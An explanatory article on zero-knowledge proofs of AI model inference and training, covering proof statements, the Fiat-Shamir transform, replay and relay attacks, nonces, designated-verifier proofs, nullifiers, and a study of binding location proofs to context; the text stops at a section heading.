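# Binding zero-knowledge proofs of AI training and inference to a model and a request

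## What does a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model establish?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a prover convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the secret data that makes it true. Researchers have applied the method to machine learning since about 2017. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review 27 studies from 2017 to August 2025 and sort them by the claim being proved: that a model gave a certain answer, that it reached a certain score on a test, or that it came from a certain training run.

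Users need such proofs because most of them use large models on somebody else's computers. A provider could answer a prompt with a smaller model than advertised, or with weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) rounded more coarsely, and the text would look much the same. Many providers keep their weights secret, so their customers cannot rerun the model to check. Trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties and statistical fingerprints all give some evidence. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a proof system for language models, argues that only a cryptographic proof requires no trust in anything except the cryptography and also lets people who have never seen the weights check an answer, even years afterwards.

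The drawback of that convenience is that anyone can copy such a proof and present it in support of a model, customer or request it was not made for.

Suppose a clinic sends a scan to a provider of diagnostic models. The provider runs its model and returns a result with a proof that the promised model produced it from this scan. The clinic checks the proof and accepts it. A month later, someone shows the same proof to a second clinic. Whether the second clinic should treat the proof as evidence of anything depends on exactly what it proves, and answering that requires some terminology.

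### Statement, circuit and witness

The *statement* is the exact claim that a proof establishes. To make a computation provable, someone must first rewrite it as a *circuit*, a list of equations that use addition and multiplication, usually modulo a prime number. The values in these equations that the verifier can see are the *public input*. The secret values that make the equations hold are the *witness*. For a circuit R and public input u, the statement is that there exists a witness w such that R(u, w) = 0.

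For the clinic, u contains the scan, the result and a short fingerprint of the model, while w contains the weights and every intermediate number in the calculation. Solberg counts about 600 billion entries in the witness when Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, processes a single text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Peng and colleagues describe a proof system as three programs. Key generation takes the circuit and produces a proving key and a *verification key*. The proving program takes the proving key, u and w, and produces a proof π. The verifying program takes the verification key, u and π, and outputs accept or reject. It does not take the witness w, so the clinic can check the result without seeing any of the weights. It also does not take dates, names or addresses, unless someone has put them into u.

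Two models with the same architecture but different weights can share one verification key, because the weights are part of the witness. A separate value, the *commitment*, identifies the model. It is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the owner cannot change them later. Sable's commitment is the top value of a hash tree. The prover hashes the data block by block, then hashes the hashes until one value remains. If the weights are open, anyone with a copy can recompute the commitment. A provider with secret weights also mixes in random values so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the weights against the commitment.

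A proof establishes only that its equations hold. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2³¹, and Solberg points out that sums inside a language model can come close to that size. If a sum exceeded the prime, an equation could hold modulo the prime but be false for ordinary integers, and a prover could alter the computation without failing the check. Sable therefore adds bounds that keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

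### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

An old protocol about exponents illustrates the three standard requirements. The prover knows a secret number s. Everybody knows h = gˢ mod q, where q is a prime too large for anyone to feasibly compute s from h. In each round, the prover picks a random r and sends a = gʳ mod q. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for r or for r + s (modulo q − 1). The verifier then raises g to the number it receives and checks that the result, mod q, is a if it asked for r, or a·h mod q if it asked for r + s.

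*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier, as happens here. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover almost never convinces the verifier of a false statement. Someone who does not know s can prepare a message that lets them answer either question, but not both, because subtracting one correct answer from the other would reveal s. They therefore pass one round with probability 1/2, and twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million. The probability that a cheating prover succeeds is called the soundness error.

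The example needs a stronger guarantee. If the powers of g run through all the numbers from 1 to q − 1, every h has some exponent, so the claim that s exists is always true. The verifier wants to be sure that the prover *knows* s, and a system that guarantees this has knowledge soundness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for commercial model services, requires knowledge soundness for AI as well, because the claim being proved is that the provider holds a complete record of a computation. The guarantee applies to whoever computed the proof, and someone who only has a copy of the proof may not hold any weights.

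*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers show this with a simulator, a procedure that produces realistic records of the conversation without using the secret. In the exponent protocol, the simulator picks the question first. If the question is r + s, it then chooses a random answer t and sets a = gᵗ/h. This record looks exactly like one from a real round, so a real round cannot have taught the verifier anything about s. An outsider therefore cannot rely on a recording of the conversation, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the questions beforehand.

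Some proofs about AI lack this property. Sable reveals some values computed from the model's internal calculations, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a provider's secret weights. Solberg therefore intends the current version for open models, and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

### The Fiat-Shamir transform

A proof that relies on the verifier's coin tosses works well when both parties are online together. A provider that has many customers, and whose auditors may check a proof a year later, needs one it can compute once and send to anyone. In the 1980s, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to produce such a proof without interacting with the verifier.

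In the *Fiat-Shamir transform*, the prover computes its first message as before, then feeds the statement and that message into a hash function. A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short, random-looking value. The prover treats this value as the verifier's question and computes the answer. If the protocol has more rounds, the prover hashes everything so far to get the next question. The list of messages is the proof, and a verifier checks it by recomputing the hashes and then testing the answers as usual.

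A cheating prover cannot tell which question a message will produce until it has fixed the message, and any change to the message produces a new question. The statement must also go into the hash, because a prover that could still change part of the statement after seeing the question could choose a statement to fit it. The security argument relies on modelling the hash as a truly random function, an idealisation called the random-oracle model.

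Retrying is easier when a hash replaces the live verifier. A live verifier would notice a million failed attempts, but a prover can evaluate a hash in private as often as it likes, so twenty coin tosses then offer little protection. Real systems aim for much smaller errors. Song assumes a cheating prover can evaluate the hash 2⁶⁴ times, including evaluations for abandoned proofs, and keeps the chance that any response outside the permitted limits is accepted to at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Solberg calculates a round-by-round error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive protocol.

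*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the transform to proofs about a version of the DeepSeek language model. The result is a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge (zk-SNARK). "Succinct" means that the proof is small and quick to check relative to the computation, and "argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power.

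The transform also changes who has reason to believe the proof. In the live protocol, only the verifier who tossed the coins could be sure that nobody had rigged them. A hash is equally convincing to everyone, so the holder of a proof can pass it on to convince others. Song assumes that customers will do this, and requires that the weights stay hidden from anyone who obtains a proof.

### The inference statement

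A *proof of inference* shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Let C be the commitment, x the input, y the output, W the weights, and A the model's architecture, meaning the fixed sequence of operations that uses the weights. The statement is:

There exists W such that Open(C, W) = 1 and A(W, x) = y.

The first condition requires W to be the weights that C fixes, and the second requires the model with those weights to output y when run on x. C, x and y are the public input. If the proof system has knowledge soundness, the verifier also learns that the prover had W.

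Much of what the proof establishes depends on the commitment. Peng and colleagues give a simpler relation, f(x) − y = 0, with the weights of f in the witness. Without the commitment, this relation would hold if any weights produced the result from the scan. A dishonest provider could easily construct such weights, for instance by setting the network's last layer to output the desired diagnosis regardless of the scan. Fixing C beforehand prevents this.

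A proof about a language model also needs a random seed, because these models usually draw each token at random from a list of likely ones. Solberg writes y = F(W, x, r), where r is a seed that the server did not choose. A Sable proof then covers every token of the reply, the random draws and the rule for stopping. According to Solberg, a proof from FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic, by default covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text, and does not check random draws. A reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. Two proofs can therefore both be called a "proof of inference" and support rather different conclusions.

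Researchers also disagree about what A should be. Ordinary AI hardware rounds its arithmetic in ways that vary with the software and the batch size, so most proof systems replace the model with an integer version whose results are exactly defined. Sable's proof is exact, but it covers the integer version, which picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions on one standard text collection. A provider who wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer model. Song regards this as a basic fault, since commercial services don't run the integer model, and proposes spot-checking the real computation within a tolerance instead. At Song's default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

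Under either approach, the statement being proved leaves out a lot, including whether the model reads scans well and whether the scan came from the patient named on the form. Song adds that such a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine carried it out.

A *proof of training*, as Peng and colleagues define it, certifies that a model's weights result from running a declared training procedure on committed data, with the agreed architecture and settings. A proof of inference, by contrast, takes the weights as given. The training examples are usually part of the witness. The statement includes no scan, diagnosis or customer, so a provider could properly show the same proof to every clinic it serves, as long as the service runs those weights.

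### Use so far

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is a September 2026 taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. Ansari found that none of the four vendors examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product. Ansari classed such proofs as "requires R&D", meaning about five to ten years away, because working demonstrations covered only small models and proofs for the largest models cost far too much to make.

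The vendor documents behind that finding date from 22 May 2026, and some of the reasoning is now out of date. On 11 August, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and published benchmarks for proofs about language models. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels these alpha results and lists two limits that it calls temporary: a 16,000-token window and integer rounding in the matrix multiplications.

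*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 November, describes FlashProve, a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, so such proofs are no longer limited to small models. The overhead remains an obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, puts it at 70 to 95 times the processor time of an ordinary run and quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress". The team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that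 its paper, Lean protocol and running code all agree. FlashProve is a prototype, so it does not contradict Ansari's finding about products.

Lagrange Labs, a smaller company that has released the code of its system DeepProve, says the system has been used to generate more than 12 million proofs. That count does not show how large the models were or whether anybody relied on the proofs. Interest seems strongest in a modest application, proving which version of a model is running. The summary *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since an auditor could then tell whether the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested.

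### One proof, two clinics

The second clinic receives C, x, y and π a month later and runs the verifying program with the same verification key as the first clinic. The program accepts because it performs the same calculation on the same numbers, which don't include the date or the recipient. It is correct to accept, since weights that open C do turn scan x into result y, and always will.

The second clinic may want to know that the provider examined its own patient's scan, that it did so today, or that the person presenting the proof has access to the model at all, but the proven statement includes none of this. The clinic could detect a mismatch by comparing x with the scan it sent, but only if it sees x in full. The provider may well have put a commitment to the scan in the public input instead, to protect the first patient's privacy. The comparison also fails if both clinics sent the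 same image, such as a standard test picture for trying out a new service. The old result is then correct, at least for a model without random draws, but the old proof is no evidence that the provider is running the promised model now, which is what the second clinic sent the picture to find out. Song lists returning a stored answer as one way a provider can cheat, since it saves the cost of running the model.

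In a *replay*, someone presents a recorded valid proof again, at another time or place. In a *relay*, someone passes messages between an honest prover and a distant verifier while both are active.

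## How do replay and relay attacks on zero-knowledge proofs work?

A replay requires only a recording of one valid proof, so it works even if the prover has since gone offline. A relay instead requires an honest prover who is answering questions at that moment and a way to pass messages between that prover and the verifier. Neither attacker needs to know the witness, and neither learns it.

Neither attack breaks soundness or knowledge soundness. When a proof is replayed, its statement is still true. In a relay, the honest prover knows the witness, and the verifier's only mistake is to believe that the attacker is that prover.

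Even very strict definitions of security make an exception for copied proofs. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) defines a form of knowledge soundness for settings in which attackers see other people's proofs. The attacker may request simulated proofs of any statements, even false ones, and must then produce valid proofs. The system is secure if an extraction procedure can recover a witness for each statement the attacker proves. An attacker who returns one of the requested proofs automatically loses. This rule is necessary because a copied proof is always valid, though the person submitting it may not know a witness. A proof system can therefore meet the definition and still accept every replayed proof.

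### The chess grandmaster and the mafia fraud

The idea of a relay is older than zero-knowledge proofs. In the chess grandmaster problem, which John Conway described in the 1970s, an amateur plays two grandmasters at once in separate rooms, taking White against one and Black against the other. The amateur copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the amateur either beats one of them or draws with both.

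Cryptographers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when Fiat and Shamir proposed that people identify themselves with zero-knowledge proofs. An identity card or credit card would prove to a shop or border post that it held a secret number. Shamir told a newspaper reporter that he could visit a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and its owners still could not impersonate him. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio responded in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (1987) with a story about a restaurant.

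Desmedt and colleagues described a relay attack they called the *mafia fraud*. A customer pays at a restaurant owned by the mafia while the owner's accomplice buys a diamond at a jeweller's, using a fake card with a secret radio link to the restaurant. The link relays the jeweller's questions to the customer's card and sends back the card's answers. The identification looks valid to both the customer and the jeweller, and the customer unknowingly pays for the diamond.

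The conspirators don't need the secret while its owner is answering questions for them, so the fraud works even though Shamir was right that the store would learn nothing about the secret. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) compare the fraud to the game against two grandmasters and note that the answers become useless as soon as the customer's identification ends. The conspirators also have to make the two identifications happen at the same time, which is easier if the customer visits often.

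Bengio and colleagues describe a variant they call the *terrorist fraud*, in which the card's owner helps the impostor, for instance by answering a border officer's questions over the radio so that someone else can enter the country. An owner could also rent out the secret, and Desmedt and colleagues concluded that the protocol identifies a secret number rather than a person.

Many people suggested mutual identification, so that customers would know whom they were dealing with. Bengio and colleagues reply that the conspirators can forward those messages too. They propose that the verifier keep the card in a metal box that blocks radio signals until the protocol ends. The restaurant could use a fake box, but this wouldn't help, because the accomplice's card would be shut inside the jeweller's real one. They concede that ultrasound or some other channel might get through. Bruce Schneier's textbook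 *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* suggests a similar remedy for chess, which is to make the amateur stay seated until the game is over.

### Distance bounding

A verifier who cannot physically isolate the prover can time the replies instead. Desmedt suggested the idea, and *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) gave the first working design. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, c, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. If an answer arrives t seconds after the question, the prover is therefore at most ct/2 away. An answer within a microsecond puts the prover within 150 metres.

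The time a prover spends on calculation blurs the measurement. If the verifier allows a card one millisecond to compute its answer, a signal could use that millisecond to travel 150 kilometres and back. Brands and Chaum therefore reduced each timed answer to a single bit that takes almost no work:

1. The prover picks k random bits m₁, …, mₖ and sends a commitment to them.
2. In round i, the verifier sends a random bit aᵢ and starts a clock. The prover at once returns bᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.
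3. After k rounds, the prover opens the commitment and signs the list of all the bits exchanged.

An impostor who waits for a distant prover's bit answers too late, and one who guesses instead is right in all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty rounds. The signature shows that the timed bits came from the holder of the long-term key. A prover who cooperates with the impostor could share the one-time bits in advance while keeping that key private, so this basic design does not prevent terrorist fraud.

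Many everyday devices lack this protection. The standard for contactless cards, ISO 14443, allows a card up to 4.949 seconds to reply, long enough for a relay over thousands of kilometres. In tests that the German automobile club ADAC published in 2024, relay equipment unlocked and started 629 of 698 vehicles. The vehicles that resisted used ultra-wideband radio to measure how long the key's signal took to arrive.

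Distance bounding works only if answering a challenge takes less time than forwarding it. If a prover needs several seconds to compute a proof, an intermediary has enough time to forward the challenge to a prover on another continent.

### Copying and nonces

An interactive proof has some built-in protection against replay. A recording of the twenty-round exponent protocol contains answers to one sequence of coin tosses, and the chance that another verifier tosses the same sequence is about one in a million.

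The Fiat-Shamir transform removes this protection, because the hash function gives every verifier the same challenge, whenever they check the proof. *Zerocash*, a 2014 design for anonymous digital money by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, relies on this property because thousands of computers in a payment network have to check each proof, and none of them could exchange messages with the payer.

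In an online election, copying someone's ballot and its proof can reveal how they voted. In Helios, a voting system that several universities have used, each voter publishes an encrypted vote with a proof that the vote is legal. *Attacking and fixing Helios*, by Cortier and Smyth, showed that another voter could submit the same ballot, or a variant of it, and so give the original voter's choice extra weight. If one of three voters copies another's ballot, the copied voter's choice wins, so the result reveals that vote. Cortier and Smyth broke a voter's privacy this way in a mock election. The proof on the copied ballot was sound because the ballot did contain a legal vote. The Helios team replied that the risk was low because an attacker would have to waste votes to learn one.

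A verifier who can send a message before the proof is made can restore protection against replay with a *nonce*, a value used only once. The verifier sends a nonce N, and the prover adds N to the data that it hashes to obtain the question. To check the proof, the verifier repeats the hash with the same N. The answers in an old proof belong to a different question, so the check fails. N has to be unpredictable, or someone could obtain a proof for it in advance. It also has to be part of the hashed data, because an attacker could replace a nonce that was only sent alongside the proof.

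Nonces make proofs somewhat less convenient. The prover must wait for N and make a new proof for each verifier. An auditor who sees the proof a year later can confirm that it includes N, but must trust the verifier's claim that N was new at the time.

A nonce does not prevent a relay attack. An intermediary can forward N to an honest prover and return a proof that is seconds old, just as the restaurant forwarded the jeweller's new questions. The proof shows that somebody made it after the verifier chose N, but not that the intermediary did. The same problem arises when a chip attests to the software it is running.

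### Designated-verifier proofs

*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes proofs that anyone can copy but that convince only their intended recipient. In one of its examples, a software company wants only paying customers to be able to check that its programs are genuine. In another, a voter wants assurance that their vote counted, without being able to prove to a coercer how they voted.

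Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, and only Bob, of a statement θ. She proves "θ is true, or I know Bob's secret key." Bob knows he did not make this proof and trusts that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that θ is true. If he shows the proof to Cindy, she learns nothing about θ, even if he also tells her all his secrets, because he could have made the same proof himself if θ were false.

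The construction uses a *trapdoor commitment*, which binds everyone except the holder of one secret key. Bob's secret key is x, and his public key is y = gˣ mod p. To commit to a number w, Alice picks a random r and computes

c = gʷyʳ mod p.

Since yʳ equals gˣʳ, the value of c depends only on the sum w + xr. Bob knows x, so for any other number w′ he can find an r′ that gives the same sum. He can therefore open c as any number, but Alice can open it only as w.

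In the non-interactive version, Alice hashes c together with her other first messages to get h, and she has to answer the question h + w. She fixed w inside c before she could compute h, so she can't control the sum. Bob can pick w after seeing h, which lets him choose his own question, as the simulator does in the exponent protocol, and produce fake proofs that look exactly like Alice's real ones.

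Designating a verifier also defeats the mafia fraud if the jeweller accepts only proofs made for the jeweller. The customer believes they are paying the restaurant, so they make a proof that can convince only the restaurant, and the jeweller rejects it. Mutual identification does not prevent the fraud because, although the customer learns who is listening, the proof remains equally convincing to everybody.

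Jakobsson and colleagues contrast their aim with that of an earlier method by Dolev, Dwork and Naor. In the earlier work's example, one researcher proves to a colleague that P ≠ NP. The colleague must not be able to claim credit for the discovery to a third researcher, who may still become convinced that the result is true. A designated-verifier proof would not convince the third researcher at all.

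The method depends on Bob knowing his own key. If Bob and Cindy generated the key together and Cindy kept part of it, Bob could not have faked the proof alone, so Cindy would have reason to believe it. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that Alice first require Bob to prove that he knows the key. Alice can also designate a group, whose members could fake the proof only by working together. Designation does not show when a proof was made, so someone could show Bob the same proof again a year later, and he would need a nonce or a record of earlier proofs to notice. A designated proof also cannot serve as public evidence, for example to a regulator whom Alice did not designate.

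### Nullifiers

Digital money needs proofs that everyone can check but that count only once. In the simplest version of Zerocash, a user creates a coin by choosing a random serial number and publishing a commitment to it. To spend the coin, the user reveals the serial number and proves that one of the commitments on the public list contains it, without showing which one. Because this proof would remain valid forever, the network records each serial number and discards any later transaction that reveals the same one. Later systems call such a one-use tag a *nullifier*.

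A nullifier also has to stop the coin's owner from spending the coin twice. The owner has the witness and can make a new proof for the same coin, which a nonce would not prevent. The full version of Zerocash therefore uses a fixed formula to compute the serial number from the owner's secret key and a number that the coin's commitment fixes. The proof shows that the owner applied the formula correctly, so every proof for that coin reveals the same serial number.

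Zcash, a currency that grew out of Zerocash, still works this way. Zebra, a Zcash node program, looks up each nullifier in both the settled and the most recent parts of the transaction record and rejects the transaction if it finds a match.

Semaphore, a protocol for anonymous group members, makes the tag specific to one purpose. Its nullifier is a hash of the member's private key and a public value called the scope. In Semaphore's voting example, the scope is the group's identifier. The application stores each voter's nullifier and rejects a second vote with the same nullifier. The same member has a different nullifier under another scope, and outsiders cannot link the two.

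Verifiers need a shared list of used tags. If two clinics kept separate lists, each would accept the same tag once, so a proof used at one could be reused at the other unless it specified which clinic it was for. Such lists can keep growing. Bowe and Miers (2025) point out in *A Note on Notes* that every validating computer in a Zerocash-style network has to keep a list of nullifiers that grows with each transaction. Deleting old entries would normally destroy unspent money. Bowe and Miers propose that outside services prove to the network that a coin is still unspent, without learning whose coin it is, so that validators can discard old nullifiers.

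A nullifier also doesn't stop someone from copying a transaction before the network records it and changing where the money goes. If the altered copy arrives first, the network treats the original as the duplicate. Ben-Sasson and colleagues saw this risk in payments from Zerocash to an ordinary Bitcoin address, because the core proof did not cover the address. They had the payer create a signing key for each transaction, prove that the coin's owner had approved that key, and sign every value in the transaction, including the address. A copy with a different address then fails the signature check.

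### Hashing the whole statement

These repairs all assume that nobody can turn one valid proof into another. The assumption fails if the designers leave something out of the Fiat-Shamir hash, and Bernhard and colleagues showed how much damage this can do.

The Fiat-Shamir transform has a *weak* version, in which the prover hashes only its first message, and a *strong* version, in which the prover also hashes the statement. The weak version is safe if the statement is fixed in advance, as in a signature scheme where the signer's public key is already known. Otherwise the prover can compute the challenge first and then choose a statement to fit it. This breaks soundness, whereas replay and relay do not.

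Helios used the weak version for all its proofs. Bernhard and colleagues found three consequences:

- Corrupt election officials and a single voter could submit one ballot that counted as any number of votes for a candidate, with a proof that looked perfectly normal.
- Officials could prevent the count from finishing while apparently proving that they had followed the rules.
- A voter could turn someone else's ballot into a different-looking ballot with the same vote and a valid proof, so a search for repeated ciphertexts (encrypted votes) would miss it.

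The attacks worked on the version of Helios in use at the time. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that cheating with a single ballot could not have changed two prominent past elections, partly because both limited how many candidates a voter could choose.

The repair adds the statement to the data being hashed, which takes almost no extra computing time. This stops a voter from altering a copied ballot but not from submitting an exact copy, so Bernhard and colleagues also have the server reject repeated ciphertexts. They proved that the two changes together keep votes private even if all but one of the officials holding the decryption keys are dishonest.

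Similar mistakes kept appearing. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2020), in *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again*, found a gap in Belenios, another voting system, even though it did not use the weak version of the transform. The gap let an attacker fake a proof after corrupting both the voting server and the decryption officials. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), reported that several implementations of modern proof systems used insecure versions of the transform that let users forge proofs, and named this class of flaws Frozen Heart. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers still knew little about the risks of weak hashing in the newer systems that cryptocurrencies were rapidly adopting.

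Complete hashing does not guarantee soundness for every protocol. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier discusses a theoretical attack that extends the transform's known failures to situations that are less strange than earlier ones but "still highly contrived". He does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. The usual danger is that a designer forgets to hash something an attacker can change.

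### Attacks and repairs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to a verifier who can speak first | A recording of a valid proof | An unpredictable nonce in the hash |
| Replay to verifiers who share a record | A recording of a valid proof | A nullifier, or a search for copies |
| Fresh proving for a second use | The witness | A nullifier computed from the owner's secret key |
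| Changing a payment's destination | A copy of a transaction that the network has not yet recorded | A signature over the whole transaction, with a key tied to the proof |
| Mafia fraud (relay) | A live, honest prover and a fast link to it | Distance bounding, a shielded box or a designated-verifier proof |
| Terrorist fraud (relay with the prover's help) | A live prover who cooperates | A shielded box; basic distance bounding is not enough |
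| Using a proof to convince outsiders | A copy of the proof | A designated-verifier proof |
| Forgery through incomplete hashing | Freedom to choose part of the statement after learning the question | Hashing the whole statement |

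## Where must the context be recorded for a replayed proof to fail?

Hashing the whole statement protects only the facts that the statement contains. If the statement includes nothing about the recipient, the date or the purpose, an old proof will pass again. A designer can add these facts to the statement or have the verifier check them separately from the proof. The separate check looks easier because it leaves the circuit unchanged. Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, worked out when the separate check fails, using an app that unlocks digital content for people who prove they are near a particular place.

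### A proof of being nearby

The app, Zairn, lets a user attach encrypted content, called a *drop*, to a point on the map. Anyone within a set distance of the point, such as 50 metres, may open the drop. Their phone proves that it is close enough without revealing exactly where it is. The public input contains the coordinates of the point and the radius r, and the witness contains the phone's coordinates. The statement is that there exist coordinates whose distance d from the point satisfies d² ≤ r².

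Suppose a café and a bookshop in the same building each leave a drop with the same map point and radius. The statement is then identical for both, so someone who opened the café's drop last week could present the same proof today to open the bookshop's. A drop's owner may also change the rules for opening it, and a proof made under the old rules looks just like one made under the new rules.

Ootani distinguishes three levels of binding:

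1. *Nonce beside the proof.* The server issues a nonce and checks that the user sends it back, but the nonce is not part of the public input.
2. *Nonce in the statement.* The nonce is a public input, so the proof is valid only with that nonce.
3. *Full context in the statement.* The public input also fixes the drop, the version of its access rules and the current time period, which Ootani calls an epoch.

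A public input prevents replay only if the verifier runs the verifying program on the proof and the public input, and also compares that input with the values it expects for this request. If an attacker submits an old proof with its old values, the comparison fails, and if the attacker submits it with the new values, the verifying program rejects the proof. A verifier that skipped the comparison would accept the old proof with its old values.

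Ootani tested this by changing the drop, rules version, epoch or nonce that the server expected, then resubmitting a valid proof. A prototype with no context in its statement accepted the proof in all four cases, and the version with full context rejected it in all four.

### Why a check beside the proof fails

A server could leave the statement unchanged and ask for separate evidence of context. For example, it could sign a token containing the drop's name, the epoch and a nonce, and require the user to return the token with the proof. This seems safe because nobody else can forge the server's signature.

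Ootani shows that it isn't. Let pub be the public input, π the proof and aux the accompanying data, such as the signed token. The server accepts if both of these hold:

Verify(vk, pub, π) = 1 and P(pub, aux) = 1,

where vk is the verification key and P is any test the server likes. The café and the bookshop have the same pub, so an old café proof passes the first test for the bookshop too. An attacker who has a genuine token for the bookshop also passes the second. Neither test checks that π and aux belong together, and π contains nothing that would let the server check. A stronger signature makes no difference, because the token really did come from the server.

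The argument assumes that the attacker can get valid accompanying data for the target. In Zairn this is easy, because the server sends a token or nonce to any user who asks to open a drop. Ootani therefore assumes an attacker who can request correctly formed data for every drop. The signed-token design works against an attacker who has only an old token, because the server can detect that the token has expired or is for a different drop. A service that issued tokens very selectively would also be harder to attack this way.

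A check that runs in the user's own app gives even less protection, because the user can modify the app and skip it.

Ootani argues that the same problem affects any proof about a property that several objects share, including those used in anonymous credentials and in services with many customers. The reasoning seems general, since it uses nothing specific to maps, but the experiments cover only location proofs.

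### The stored-digest design

One design that relies on server records does stop an old proof from working for another drop. For each request, the server creates a new nonce, stores its hash N and records which drop the request was for. The phone puts N into the public input of its proof. When the proof arrives, the server looks up the nonce's drop and compares the N in the public input with the stored one. An old café proof contains the N from the café request, which does not match any N stored for the bookshop.

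This fits the argument above because N is part of the statement. Ootani calls the design a hybrid, in which the proof fixes the nonce and the server's records connect the nonce to a drop.

The hybrid is easy to build incorrectly. A programmer might have the server look up the nonce sent with the proof but forget to compare it with the N in the public input. Ootani built a version with this mistake. It passed the functional tests because honest users always send matching values, but it accepted old proofs for other drops.

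The design also needs a different nonce for every request. If the café and the bookshop share a nonce, they also share N, and the comparison succeeds for either drop.

### Sharing a nonce between requests

Ootani estimates that, with 100-millisecond network round trips, opening ten drops takes about 1.85 seconds if the phone fetches a new nonce for each and 0.95 seconds if all ten share one. A server could presumably avoid most of the extra delay by sending ten nonces in one reply, but it would still have to store and track them all. For people who open many drops in quick succession, Ootani considers the natural default to be a nonce that everyone shares until the epoch ends.

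The table shows whether each design accepts an old proof for a different drop at the same map point in the same epoch, when the attacker can freely request nonces and tokens.

| Design | Shared nonce | New nonce for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token beside the proof | Accepts | Accepts |
| Stored digest, with the comparison | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nonce in the statement | Accepts | Rejects |
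| Full context in the statement | Rejects | Rejects |

To test the shared nonce, Ootani generated 5, 10 and then 20 proofs for different drops at a single venue and presented each proof for every other drop, making 20, 90 and 380 attempts. Every attempt succeeded when the statement contained only the nonce, and none succeeded when it contained the full context.

These results were predictable because two drops with the same map point, radius, epoch and nonce have identical public inputs, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not tell which drop a proof was for. The experiment confirms that the code behaves as designed, but it does not show how often the problem would arise in practice.

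To estimate that, Ootani counted the shops and other amenities on OpenStreetMap within 50 metres of seven places in four countries. The counts ranged from 3 at Tama-Center to 23 at Kichijoji station, both in Tokyo, with 11 at Times Square and 15 at Oxford Circus. If each had a drop, there would be between 6 and 506 possible transfers in every one-minute epoch. These figures are best read as upper limits because they assume that all the drops at a venue share a map point. Neighbouring shops might well choose different points, and a proof for one point fails at another.

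### The context digest

Zairn does not put the name of the drop and the version of its rules into the public input directly. The server combines them with the epoch in a single value, the *context digest*:

C = H(LP(drop, version, epoch)).

H applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, and reduces the result modulo the circuit's prime p, which is about 2²⁵⁴. LP joins the three fields into one string, with a four-digit label before each field giving its length in bytes.

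Take the drop "drop-42", version 2 of its rules and epoch 7. The name has seven characters and the other fields have one each, so the labelled fields are

0007drop-42, 00012 and 00017,

and LP joins them into 0007drop-420001200017. The server hashes this string and reduces the result modulo p to get C.

Without the labels, the string would be drop-4227. Drop "drop-4", with version 22 of its rules in epoch 7, would produce the same string, and so the same C. A proof for one drop would then pass for the other if they had the same map point and nonce. With the labels, the second string is 0006drop-400022200017, which differs from the first. The labels always prevent this confusion, because someone reading from the left knows where each field ends. A comma between fields would also work, but only if no field could contain a comma.

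NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, an official US standard, addresses ambiguous encoding with TupleHash, a hash function that labels each item in a list with its length. TupleHash gives different results for the lists ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd"), although both join up to "abcd". Celi reports in *zkLogin* that a widely used method of authorising blockchain transactions through an ordinary web login had weaknesses due to ambiguous input formats and missing context, even though its zero-knowledge proofs were sound.

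The reduction modulo p adds a negligible risk that two different SHA-256 results will leave the same remainder. By Ootani's formula, an attacker who tried 2⁶⁴ inputs would find such a pair with probability below 2⁻¹²⁶.

All parts of the system also have to encode the fields the same way. Ootani simulated five small maintenance changes, such as reordering the fields. A server that recalculated the digest when a proof arrived rejected honest users after each change. Designs that kept the digest from the time of issue still worked.

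### Domain separation

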